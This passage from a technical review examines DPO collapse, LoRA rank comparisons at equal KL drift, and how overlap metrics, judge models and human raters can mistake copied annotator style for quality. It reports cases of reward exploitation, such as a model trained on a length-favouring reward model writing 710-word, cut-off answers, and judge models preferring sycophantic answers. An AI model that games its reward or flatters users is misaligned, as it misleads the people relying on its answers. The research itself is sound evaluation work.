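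The cause was a shift in the model's internal activity that was nearly the same for every token in both chosen and rejected answers. A ranking loss depends only on differences between answers, so such a shift barely changes it. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3. It also steadily raised one token's score until it was higher than every other token's. When Li and colleagues added the same shift to an untrained model, that model collapsed too, but random shifts of equal size did not cause collapse.

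Standard DPO didn't collapse, even with three times the usual amount of training. The loss that caused most of the collapses averages log-probabilities over an answer's tokens, while DPO adds them up. In the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.1, a DPO pair has little further effect once the gap has widened by 40 nats, which is only 0.13 nats per token for a 300-token answer. With an averaged loss and $\beta$ at 1, reaching the same point takes 4 nats per token, so training keeps widening the gap for much longer. SimPO, which also averages, did cause collapse in some long runs. Ferrao and colleagues also used SimPO, but nobody has checked whether the same mechanism ruined their model's answers.

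No annotator wrote "textt", so copying annotators' style can't explain this decline. Held-out preference data can also be a badly misleading guide to the quality of a model's writing. In 17 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked unseen answers better tended to write text that two reward models scored lower.

### Comparing ranks at equal drift

In the full fine-tuning runs by Li and colleagues, the point of collapse depended on the sum of the learning rate over all steps, which implies that doubling the learning rate would halve the number of steps before collapse. A lower $\beta$ also lets a model drift further, and the preference experiments showed that a higher rank can too. If a rank-64 adapter does worse than a rank-8 one after the same number of steps, it may only have peaked earlier.

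In a hypothetical example, two adapters have exactly the same relationship between quality and drift, $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}\,(1 - 0.2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}})$, but the larger one moves faster:

| Steps | Rank 8, KL divergence | Rank 8, quality gain | Rank 64, KL divergence | Rank 64, quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.2 | 9 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 9 | 1.2 | 16 | 0.8 |

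The two adapters are equally good at equal KL divergence, but when compared at equal step counts, rank 64 looks better at 100 steps and appears to overfit at 400.

Published rank sweeps often fix the number of training steps, as Blair and colleagues' did. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) compared ranks 8 to 128 over 100 steps on school mathematics and found average rewards between 0.824 and 0.844. This suggests that rank made little difference in the first 100 steps, but it could still matter later. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a method for image generators, raises the rank in stages as training proceeds. If quality fell late in such a run, the higher rank and the longer training would both be possible causes.

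Researchers can compare models at equal drift in several ways. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes adjusting $\beta$ during reinforcement learning until the model reaches a chosen KL divergence. DPO has no direct equivalent, but a researcher can train adapters of each rank with several values of $\beta$ and plot quality against the resulting divergence. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) used this design in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* to compare training methods, though not ranks.

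The same work points to a cheaper option. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. If $f_\theta$ and $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the logits of the trained and reference models, the mixture

$$\lambda f_\theta + (1-\lambda) f_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

approximates a model trained with $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. At $\lambda = 0$ it is the reference model, and at $\lambda = 1$ the trained one. A researcher could choose $\lambda$ separately for each rank so that all the models end up equally far from the start, without training any of them again. The approximation assumes that training has reached its exact solution, which short runs may not do.

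Comparing each rank's best checkpoint is more useful to someone who only wants the best model. But the scores are noisy: with 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Picking the highest of several such scores exaggerates quality, so the prompts used to choose a checkpoint shouldn't also be used to compare the winners. If scores from the same annotators or judge model are used to choose the checkpoint, the choice will also favour their style.

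Equal KL divergence doesn't guarantee equal change in the behaviour that matters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against using it to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ both to improve and to get worse. Adapters of different ranks trained with the same loss should be easier to compare, but Ferrara and colleagues' most biased adapter had the smallest divergence of the three models they trained. An answer's divergence is also summed over its tokens, so a model that learns to write answers twice as long can double its divergence without changing any more per token. Researchers who compare ranks should therefore report divergence both per answer and per token.

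## Human evaluation against automatic measures

Studies that compare adapters at equal drift must still choose how to score the answers. Most studies measure an answer's overlap with a reference text, ask a judge model to rate it, or ask people to rate it. Any of these scores can rise because a model has picked up its annotators' habits, so a study that relies on only one of them could miss overshoot.

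### Overlap with a reference answer

A reference-based metric compares a model's answer with one that somebody wrote in advance. One of the most common, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, the answer $m$ and the reference $n$, then

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common.

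Suppose an annotator's label consists of two sentences, "Great question! You should take the tablets twice a day with food." That is 12 words. Three models answer the same question:

| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question! You should take the tablets once a day with food." | No | 0.92 |
| "You should take the tablets twice a day with food." | Yes | 0.91 |
| "Take one with breakfast and one with dinner." | Yes | 0.20 |

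The answer with the wrong dose gets the highest score because it misses only one matching word, while an answer that leaves out the courtesy misses two. Two words matter less in a longer reference, but a longer reference also contains more of the annotator's habits. BERTScore, another common metric, gives partial credit for paraphrases because it compares words by their representations inside a language model, but it doesn't check whether the dose is correct either.

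ROUGE isn't a good measure of style. Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) decided against using it to compare personal writing styles in *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning* because a formal email and a casual one with similar content can get similar scores. A rise in ROUGE therefore shows only that a model's wording has moved closer to the references, which could be due to style, substance or both.

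Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such metrics for a rank sweep in *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*. They collected 360 exercises from an undergraduate engineering course and rewrote every solution under the same three headings: Solution, Method and Teaching Points. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models to imitate 270 of the solutions and tested them on 54 others. The gains in the table are relative to the same model without an adapter.

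| Model | Rank | Validation loss | Gain in ROUGE-L | Gain in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4 | 0.883 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 0.827 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| 3 billion | 16 | 0.808 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 0.799 | 0.041 | 0.021 |
| 7 billion | 8 | 0.760 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| 7 billion | 16 | 0.733 | 0.087 | 0.033 |

ROUGE-L was highest at rank 16, the largest rank tested, for both models. The adapters also learned the template. Before training, the larger model used the heading "Solution" in 9% of its answers and "Method" in 17%. With an adapter of any rank, it used both headings in every answer. Its use of "Teaching Points" rose from 56% of answers before training to 87% at rank 4 and 96% at rank 16.

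The headings can't explain much of the gain between ranks 4 and 16, because the larger model already included two of the three headings in every answer at rank 4. The rest could come from the annotators' phrasing and order of steps, or from better engineering. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and Lu and colleagues say the improvement is in form and style and doesn't establish better reasoning.

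The sweep also stopped too early to reveal a decline. In all six runs, validation loss was lowest at step 170, the last step of training (five epochs of 270 examples in batches of eight). Lu and colleagues set α to twice the rank and used one learning rate throughout, so the rank-16 adapters also took larger early steps and may simply have been further along in training. They used a single seed.

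### When a judge model doesn't confirm the gain

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *When Metrics Disagree*, compared overlap scores with a judge's verdicts. They trained a LoRA adapter for the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 5,000 doctor-patient conversations. They call the conversations authentic in the abstract, but write in the data description that ChatGPT generated them from a database of diseases. The overlap scores therefore measure how closely the model's wording resembles ChatGPT's.

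| Measure | Original model | With the adapter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, 84 conversations | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| ROUGE-L, 84 conversations | 0.170 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4, accuracy (1 to 5), 20 questions | 2.80 | 2.65 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4, comprehensiveness (1 to 5), 20 questions | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, helpfulness (1 to 5), 20 questions | 3.25 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, relevance (1 to 5), 20 questions | 2.75 | 2.60 | 0.69 |

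All five overlap scores that Sun and colleagues tried rose significantly for the adapted model, but GPT-4, which wasn't told which model had written each answer, scored it slightly lower on every criterion. They call this a profound disagreement.

That word is stronger than the results justify. The two models' accuracy scores over 20 questions totaled 56 and 53, an average difference of 0.15 points per question. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.37, so the test could reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. GPT-4's scores give no sign that the answers improved as the overlap increased, but they also don't show that the answers got worse.

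One published sample suggests that the adapter learned to go straight to a single diagnosis, as ChatGPT had in the reference answer. For a patient with a hoarse voice, the reference suspects a vocal cord polyp and orders tests. The original model listed common causes, starting with viral infections and overuse. The adapted model named one likely cause, a vocal cord lesion, and proposed tests to confirm it. This approach matches the reference, which raises its overlap scores, but a doctor would have to judge whether it is better medicine, and no doctor rated the answers. Sun and colleagues had hoped for human review and conclude that it remains indispensable.

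### A judge that liked 710 words

A judge model can assess meaning, but it has its own biases. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a case in which those biases hid a serious fault. (This is a different Li from the one who studied the "textt" collapse.) They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on everyday questions and writing tasks, using four rewards: ROUGE-L; BERTScore; GRM-Llama-3B, a general-purpose reward model trained on 80,000 preference pairs; and their own PrefBERT, a much smaller model that compares an answer with a reference and predicts the rating a person would give it.

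GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on a test set of about 3,300 prompts. Four of the researchers also scored answers to a sample of 150 prompts by the same criteria, with the models' names hidden.

| Training | GPT-4's score | Human score | Words per answer | Answers with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| Reward: ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| Reward: BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
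| Reward: GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |
| Reward: PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 | 16% |

GPT-4 rated the GRM-trained and PrefBERT-trained models almost equally, but the human raters put them 0.8 points apart. They placed the GRM-trained model well below the untrained one and found its answers far too wordy. During training, its reward had risen closely with answer length, and by step 60 it was already writing up to the 1,024-token limit. Many answers may therefore have been cut off mid-sentence, which could explain why the raters called them incomplete. GPT-4's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion, but its scores hardly reflected it.

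Here the reward model and the judge both gave higher scores to longer responses, so the judge's scores couldn't show that training had exploited this bias. The same would happen if an adapter picked up a habit from its annotators that also raised the judge's scores.

Training directly for a high ROUGE-L, an overlap metric, raised the human score by only 0.1 and increased the share of repeated word pairs in the answers from 4.7% to 8.6%. Imitating the references gave the worst answers, according to both GPT-4 and the human raters. Some of those references were Reddit posts, and Li and colleagues think the model picked up both their casual style and their thin content.

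The human scores need some caution. The raters had designed PrefBERT, and hiding a model's name does little when its answers are nearly three times as long as the others'. The reporting also contains errors. PrefBERT's overall human score of 3.36 is lower than its score on each of the three prompt sets that make up the total (3.5 to 3.6), and several of the published percentages are impossible with 150 ratings per model but would fit 82. A gap of 0.8 points is too large to be chance even with 82 ratings, though blinded outsiders might have found a smaller one. Formatting also influenced the raters, who often noted that the formatted answers were more readable.

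People sometimes notice factual errors that an automatic judge misses. Shashidhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with a compressed form of LoRA on people's emails, reviews and magazine articles. They compared it with a system in which the small model describes the person's preferences and a much larger model writes the text. GPT-4o judged the second system's text closer to the real one 84% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. In interviews afterwards, people said the fine-tuned model often made up crucial information. The percentages alone don't show that these errors explain people's preference, because people also favoured the second system more strongly than GPT-4o did in most of the other comparisons, and the larger model would have had an advantage anyway.

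### Raters who took style for ability

People can also make the judge's mistake, and the best-known example dates from 2023. Many groups were then training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to catch up cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested how well this worked. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, reports experiments with base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and 0.3 to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

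The first results impressed the researchers because the trained models followed instructions far better than before, and crowdworkers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. GPT-4 gave the best of the models a similar rating, according to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Open source language models are no match for GPT 4 and co*. Tests of particular abilities then showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style and persona and had become better at following instructions, but had hardly improved at factual accuracy, programming or problem solving.

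The crowdworkers were responding to confident, well-organised answers, and without specialist knowledge they could easily miss that the content was wrong. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on 100,000 of ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of prompts did not improve the score, but training on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test improved it greatly. Broad imitation data therefore mostly taught style, although targeted data could also teach factual knowledge.

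These models are all long out of date, but raters could make the same mistake with any model that writes better than it reasons. The mistake also shows a gap in the definition of copied style given at the start, which depends on whether readers outside the labelling group think a feature improves the answer. The crowdworkers were outside readers and thought it did, so the definition works only if such readers can tell whether an answer is right.

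### Experts judging a model trained on their own data

Specialists can check the facts, but they may also have produced the labels. Both points apply to *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026). Seven scholars in three teams spent about a year writing and selecting answers that follow a framework grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. They produced about 2,800 model answers and 5,400 preference pairs.

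The researchers added the new answers and preference pairs to the much larger training data of a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The new answers made up about one in a thousand of the examples for imitation. One version was trained with only the new answers added, a second with the new preference pairs as well (through DPO), and a baseline with neither. The three team leads then compared the versions on 150 new prompts, 50 written by each lead, without knowing which version was which.

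| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against new answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against new answers and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| New answers against new answers and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

Both trained versions clearly beat the baseline. Their answers were also much longer, averaging 340 and 335 words against the baseline's 152. Sencar and colleagues report that they were about 2.7 times as long, but their figures give 2.2. The longer an answer was relative to the baseline's, the more likely it was to win, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.25.

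Sencar and colleagues argue that some of the length was intended. Under the framework, answers should give context and a fair account of scholarly disagreement, which takes space, and the assessors' instructions listed completeness as a criterion. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a separate effect of wordiness. Only the last row of the table compares answers of equal average length, and the difference there wasn't statistically significant. This result is inconclusive because those two versions also shared most of their training.

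The assessors rarely agreed on individual prompts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14 overall. All three nevertheless favoured the trained versions over the baseline.

Each lead had written a third of the prompts, so Sencar and colleagues checked whether the leads favoured the trained models on their own team's prompts. They pooled all three comparisons and counted a win for either trained version. Team 1's lead preferred the trained versions in 50% of verdicts on the team's own prompts and 21% on the others. The other two leads preferred them less often on their own team's prompts than on the others (45% against 62% for Team 2, and 47% against 65% for Team 3). Sencar and colleagues concluded that there was no consistent favouritism.

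That check mixes an assessor's bias with differences between the prompts. The published results allow a better one, which compares different assessors on the same prompts. The following table gives the share of verdicts for the version trained on the new answers over the baseline:

| Prompts written by | Lead of Team 1 | Lead of Team 2 | Lead of Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 64% | 94% | 82% |
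| Team 2 | 18% | 44% | 38% |
| Team 3 | 24% | 36% | 62% |

Team 1's lead looked biased only because the trained model did very well on Team 1's prompts, whoever judged them. That lead was the least generous of the three assessors on those prompts. Every assessor and every set of prompts appears equally often on the diagonal, where assessors judged their own prompts, so the diagonal average can be compared directly with the average of the other six cells. The averages are 57% on own prompts and 49% on the others' prompts, a difference small enough to be chance. For the version that also received the preference pairs, the two averages are almost identical (45.5% and 45.8%). The conclusion of Sencar and colleagues therefore holds up.

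The three leads could also be biased in a way that neither check would reveal, without favouring their own prompts. They had helped to devise the framework, write the training answers and approve the rest. If they share a taste for a certain way of building an argument, the trained models will have learned it and the baseline won't have, so all three would prefer the trained models on everyone's prompts. Ruling this out would require scholars who know the tradition equally well but had no part in making the data.

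### Designing the comparison

The most important requirement for measuring copied style is to use raters who neither labelled the model's training data nor wrote the instructions for those who did. They should come from the people the model is meant to serve, and there should be more than a handful of them. With three or four raters, even thousands of comparisons will measure only those raters' preferences.

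Blinding raters takes more than hiding the models' names and shuffling the order of the answers, because a habit as visible as a 710-word average still identifies the model. Such clues are less useful to raters who have never seen the models' training results. Researchers can also run a second comparison on pairs of similar length, although this leaves out the prompts on which the models differ most, or correct statistically for length and other features.

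Raters should score substance and form separately, because a single overall judgment doesn't show whether an adapter has become more accurate or more polished. In the tablets example, a rater could give the first answer a low score for substance and a high one for form, and might do the reverse for the third answer. If a higher rank raised only the form scores, and only among raters who had labelled the training data, copied style would be the likely cause.

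Asking for two scores may not be enough, because a well-written answer can seem more accurate than it is. The crowdworkers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* needed a way to check the facts. Researchers can give raters a list of the points a correct answer must contain, time to look up claims, or specialist training. Some prompts should also have answers that a program can verify. The program needs checking too, since a lenient one can favour a particular adapter's way of answering. This may have happened with Figuerola Hurtado's short answers.

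### How many comparisons are enough

Overshoot might be slight. If raters really prefer the rank-16 adapter to the rank-64 one in 55% of comparisons, that is hard to tell from an even split in a small sample.

If the two adapters were equally good, the share of wins in $n$ comparisons would vary around 50% with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as different from 50% when it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. Researchers usually also want an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the preference is real. For this, the true win rate $p$ must lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold, now using the standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $n$ gives

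$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

With $p = 0.55$, the top of the fraction is 1.399 and the bottom is 0.05, so $n$ is about 783. The number grows quickly as the preference gets weaker:

| True win rate | Comparisons with a winner | Total comparisons if half are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 94 |
| 60% | 194 | 388 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,566 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 9,800 |

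The last column matters because ties don't help decide between two adapters. When Sencar and colleagues compared their two trained versions, raters picked a winner in only 49% of verdicts, and the version trained with the preference pairs won 57% of those. Confirming a preference of that size would take about 370 verdicts with a winner, or about 750 in all, each on a different prompt. They had 450 verdicts on 150 prompts, so their result is compatible with a real but modest benefit from the preference pairs.

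Several verdicts on the same pair of answers are worth less than verdicts on different pairs, because the raters are reacting to the same text. If $k$ raters judge each pair and their verdicts have correlation $\rho$, each pair is worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts. With three raters and a correlation of 0.14, taking the kappa above as a rough guide, that comes to 2.3. About 335 pairs would then do the work of 783, at the cost of roughly 1,000 verdicts. If the raters always agreed, the second and third would add nothing, and the study would need all 783 pairs.

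A rank sweep needs even more comparisons, because each additional rank tested adds another chance of a false positive. Testing four ranks against a fifth, with a stricter threshold to correct for this, takes about 1,110 comparisons for each of the four, or about 4,450 in total before allowing for ties. At five minutes per comparison, that is about 370 hours of reading, which may be one reason nobody has published a rank sweep with blind human ratings.

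## How to detect and diagnose copied style

A developer who can't afford hundreds of hours of human reading can look for copied style with cheaper tests. These tests can show whether a human comparison is worth paying for and what it should examine, but they can't replace outside readers, because copied style depends by definition on what those readers think.

### Testing on annotators the model has never seen

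Before training, the developer sets aside all labels from some annotators and a sample of labels from the rest. No test prompt should appear in the training data. After training, the developer checks how often the adapter's implicit reward ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, separately for the familiar and unseen annotators.

A gap between the two accuracies doesn't prove much by itself. The unseen annotators may have been careless, or their pairs may have been harder to tell apart. Individuals also vary a great deal. When Geva and colleagues held out one productive OpenBookQA annotator at a time, accuracy ranged from 13.5 points below that of a random split to 8.2 points above it. A developer should therefore hold out a group of annotators and compare how the gap changes with rank:

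$$(F_{128} - U_{128}) - (F_8 - U_8)$$

$F$ is accuracy on familiar annotators, $U$ is accuracy on unseen ones, and the subscript is the rank. Both adapters are tested on the same pairs, so the difficulty of those pairs largely cancels out. If the larger adapter gains 5 points over the smaller one on familiar annotators and 1 point on unseen ones, the result is 4 points, and most of its extra accuracy on familiar annotators comes from something specific to the people who labelled its training data.

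With 2,000 pairs in each group and accuracies near 70%, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. If the errors were independent, the 4-point result would have a standard error of about two points. It is usually smaller because both adapters are evaluated on the same pairs. But one person's labels aren't independent, so the developer should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole annotators, not individual pairs.

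A positive result can also reflect the familiar annotators' shared opinions about substance, such as a preference for cautious medical advice. If both groups share a habit, the result can be near zero even though the model has copied it.

### Correcting a win rate for style

Once an adapter has written answers and readers or a judge model have compared them, the developer can estimate how much of its win rate comes from visible style. The usual method adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

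$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k x_k\Big)$$

Each $x_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or number of headings. The regression estimates $\gamma_k$, how much that feature affects the verdicts, and $\theta_A - \theta_B$, A's lead over B when their answers match on every listed feature.

Suppose the regression gives a rank-128 adapter a lead of 0.08 over a rank-8 one, and gives length a coefficient of 0.30 per 100 extra words. If the larger adapter's answers are 80 words longer, its total lead is 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32, which corresponds to a win rate of 58%. At equal length, its win rate is 52%.

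Length-controlled AlpacaEval, introduced in 2024, applies this idea to a judge model's verdicts. It fits a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then reports the predicted win rate when the length difference is zero. Style control on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) does something similar with the public's votes by adding differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model behind the ranking.

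The main objection to both is that they can remove real quality. An adapter that has learned to mention a medicine's side effects will write longer answers, and the regression may attribute some of the value of that information to length. The correction can also remove too little, because features that nobody measured, such as a confident tone, still affect the win rate. The corrected win rate can therefore overstate or understate the improvement in substance, and developers should report it beside the uncorrected one. If the two differ as much as 58% and 52%, someone should read the extra text to see whether it adds anything useful.

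The regression also works only if the style difference varies from pair to pair. If the larger adapter puts three headings in every answer and the smaller one uses none, no number of votes can show whether readers preferred the headings or the larger adapter. Adding comparisons with other models helps, as does editing some answers so that both answers in a pair have the same layout.

### Changing only the style

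Editing answers gives the developer more control than regression does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used editing to test five habits: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote each answer to add a habit, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites. Because both carried traces of rewriting, the habit was the main difference between them.

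The researchers tested four reward models and three judge models on these pairs. People also judged 100 pairs for each habit, and the majority of three judgements decided each pair. The researchers then calculated each model's skew, the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the habit, and its miscalibration, the share in which it disagrees with the human majority.

A high skew alone doesn't indicate a fault. The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists about as much, so miscalibration was only about 15%. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The judge models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who used one of those judges to compare adapters could easily mistake a more sycophantic adapter for a better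 one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The researchers suggest that the reward models exaggerate such imbalances. Skew can't establish this, because it measures how often one version scores higher, not by how much. Under Bradley-Terry, a 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of 0.18 points. A reward model that had learned exactly that gap would still score the jargon version higher in every pair that differed only in jargon. The average score gap is a better measure of strength, because the same formula converts it into a choice rate that can be compared with the annotators'.

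To test an adapter this way, the developer calculates its implicit reward for both versions of each answer and averages the difference at each rank. The developer can also take ordinary labelled pairs, move the headings from the chosen answer to the rejected one, and count how often the adapter's preference flips. More flips at rank 128 than at rank 8 would suggest that the larger adapter relies more on headings. Rewriting can lose a fact or make a sentence clumsy, so the test should include pairs in which the rewriting model changed the wording but not the style.

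The researchers then tried to remove the reward models' habits with more training. They took pairs in which neither answer showed a habit, had GPT-4o add the habit to the rejected answer, and trained on the result. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With only 100 human-judged pairs per habit, changes this small could be partly due to chance. A rise is plausible for structure, though, because the new pairs taught the models to prefer answers without lists, even though people had liked the lists. This is some evidence for the objection that correcting style can remove something readers value.

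### Training on ties

Another approach teaches a model to ignore a style difference instead of penalising it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add ties to the training data, meaning pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in style. They label one answer in each tie as chosen at random. If $m$ is the gap between the two implicit rewards, the expected DPO loss on a tie is

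$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is lowest when $m$ is zero, so training pushes the model towards indifference between the two styles.

Their theory uses a simplified model that scores each answer by adding up weighted features, some for substance and some for style. It also assumes that the reward gaps stay small. Take a single style feature that is unrelated to substance, and let $\mu$ be its average lead in chosen answers over rejected ones. Let $V$ be the average squared style difference in ordinary pairs. DPO then gives style a weight of $2\mu/\beta V$. If ordinary pairs make up a share $q$ of the data and the ties have an average squared style difference $T$, the weight shrinks to a fraction

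$$\frac{qV}{qV + (1-q)T}$$

of its former size. With 30% ties whose style differences are as large as those in ordinary pairs, 70% of the weight remains. If the squared differences in the ties are five times as large, about 32% remains. The weight on substance doesn't change, because the two answers in a tie have the same substance.

Collecting more ordinary pairs doesn't have this effect, because $\mu$ and $V$ stay the same. In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs where the style cue pointed the wrong way stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With ties making up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70%.

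In Moya and colleagues' equations, the style weight eventually falls to zero if the labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly and depend only on substance, even when style and substance are correlated. The model may pick up the style early in training and unlearn it later. This is an exception to their description of reliance on style as the general outcome of preference training. Lasting reliance therefore needs a cause besides correlation, such as annotators who reward the style or a model that can't represent the substance well enough. Extra adapter capacity could help in the second case.

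They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose the better of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the number of employees, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The researchers tested the model with that correlation kept, removed and reversed. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, adds results for ties that differed little in the irrelevant details.

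| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie helped with little loss of performance when the correlation held, and ties with large differences helped most when it was reversed. However, a correlation of 0.99 is much stronger than most annotators' habits, and it leaves very few training pairs from which the model could learn that the number of employees doesn't matter.

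Ties are hard to find among real answers. A reader of the post objected that someone has to know which answers are equally good, and the reply accepts that the method can't improve on the best judgement available. Annotators with a strong style preference make this worse. Someone who likes headings may rate a plain answer and a slightly less accurate one with headings as a tie, and training on that tie teaches the model to make the same trade-off. Outside readers should therefore judge the ties, or the developer should create them by editing one answer.

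Adding tied pairs to DPO's training data can also lower performance. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) added labelled ties in translation and summarising without this drop by changing DPO's loss to give ties their own probability.

### Ties as a measuring instrument

Ties are also useful for diagnosis, even if nobody trains on them. The two answers in a perfect tie differ only in style, so any gap between their implicit rewards shows reliance on style. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, average the squared gap over a held-out set of ties:

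$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2$$

A developer could calculate $E$ for adapters of several ranks, using the same ties and the same $\beta$. If $E$ rises with rank, the larger adapters separate the two styles more strongly. Squaring keeps opposite preferences from cancelling, but it also counts random differences in wording, so the developer needs a second set of ties that differ only in wording. $E$ is also based on the implicit reward, which can differ from what the model writes. For example, Ferrara and colleagues' DPO models had learned about Markdown but didn't use it much more often.

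In the same study, Moya and colleagues use the gap to decide which ties are worth training on. A tie's influence on the model is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the gap, so a tie with a gap of 2 has about 15 times as much influence as one with a gap of 0.1. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks and tested them with the style cue reversed. One task was again choosing hotels. In the other, the safer of two answers was always the better one, and during training it usually had more emojis.

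| 500 ties added | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 ties with the largest gaps did better than 750 random ones. These results show that ties can reduce an adapter's reliance on a cue, at least when the researchers know the cue and can edit it precisely. Even with the selected ties, the emoji model was wrong on almost a third of the reversed pairs.

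### Planting a habit and looking for it

A developer can check any of these tests by planting a harmless habit in the training data. For example, they might add an unnecessary date to some chosen answers, train adapters at several ranks, and count how often each adapter adds a date to new answers. A test that can't detect the planted habit probably won't detect an unknown one of similar strength.

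Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted such cues in either 10% or 90% of the training pairs. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. They tested each method with three sizes of Llama, nine datasets and both levels of contamination, for a total of 162 trained models.

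On several sets of questions about documents, supervised fine-tuning scored about 40% to 48%, while DPO and KTO scored about 30% to 34%. DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic problems. Raising the share of contaminated pairs to 90% often reduced accuracy, but sometimes made no difference or improved it.

These scores don't show which method copied the cues most. A method can score higher at both 10% and 90% because it suits the task, so the change between the two levels matters more than the ranking. Shuieh and colleagues also scored whether the core task was done correctly, so a correct answer with a pointless date would still pass. A comparison of adapter ranks should record both accuracy and how often the planted habit appears.

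### Auditing the labels before training

Developers can also look for habits in the data before fine-tuning. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) do this without choosing the features in advance. They embed both answers in a pair, subtract one embedding from the other, and use a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into features that people can describe. They then use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the annotators' choices.

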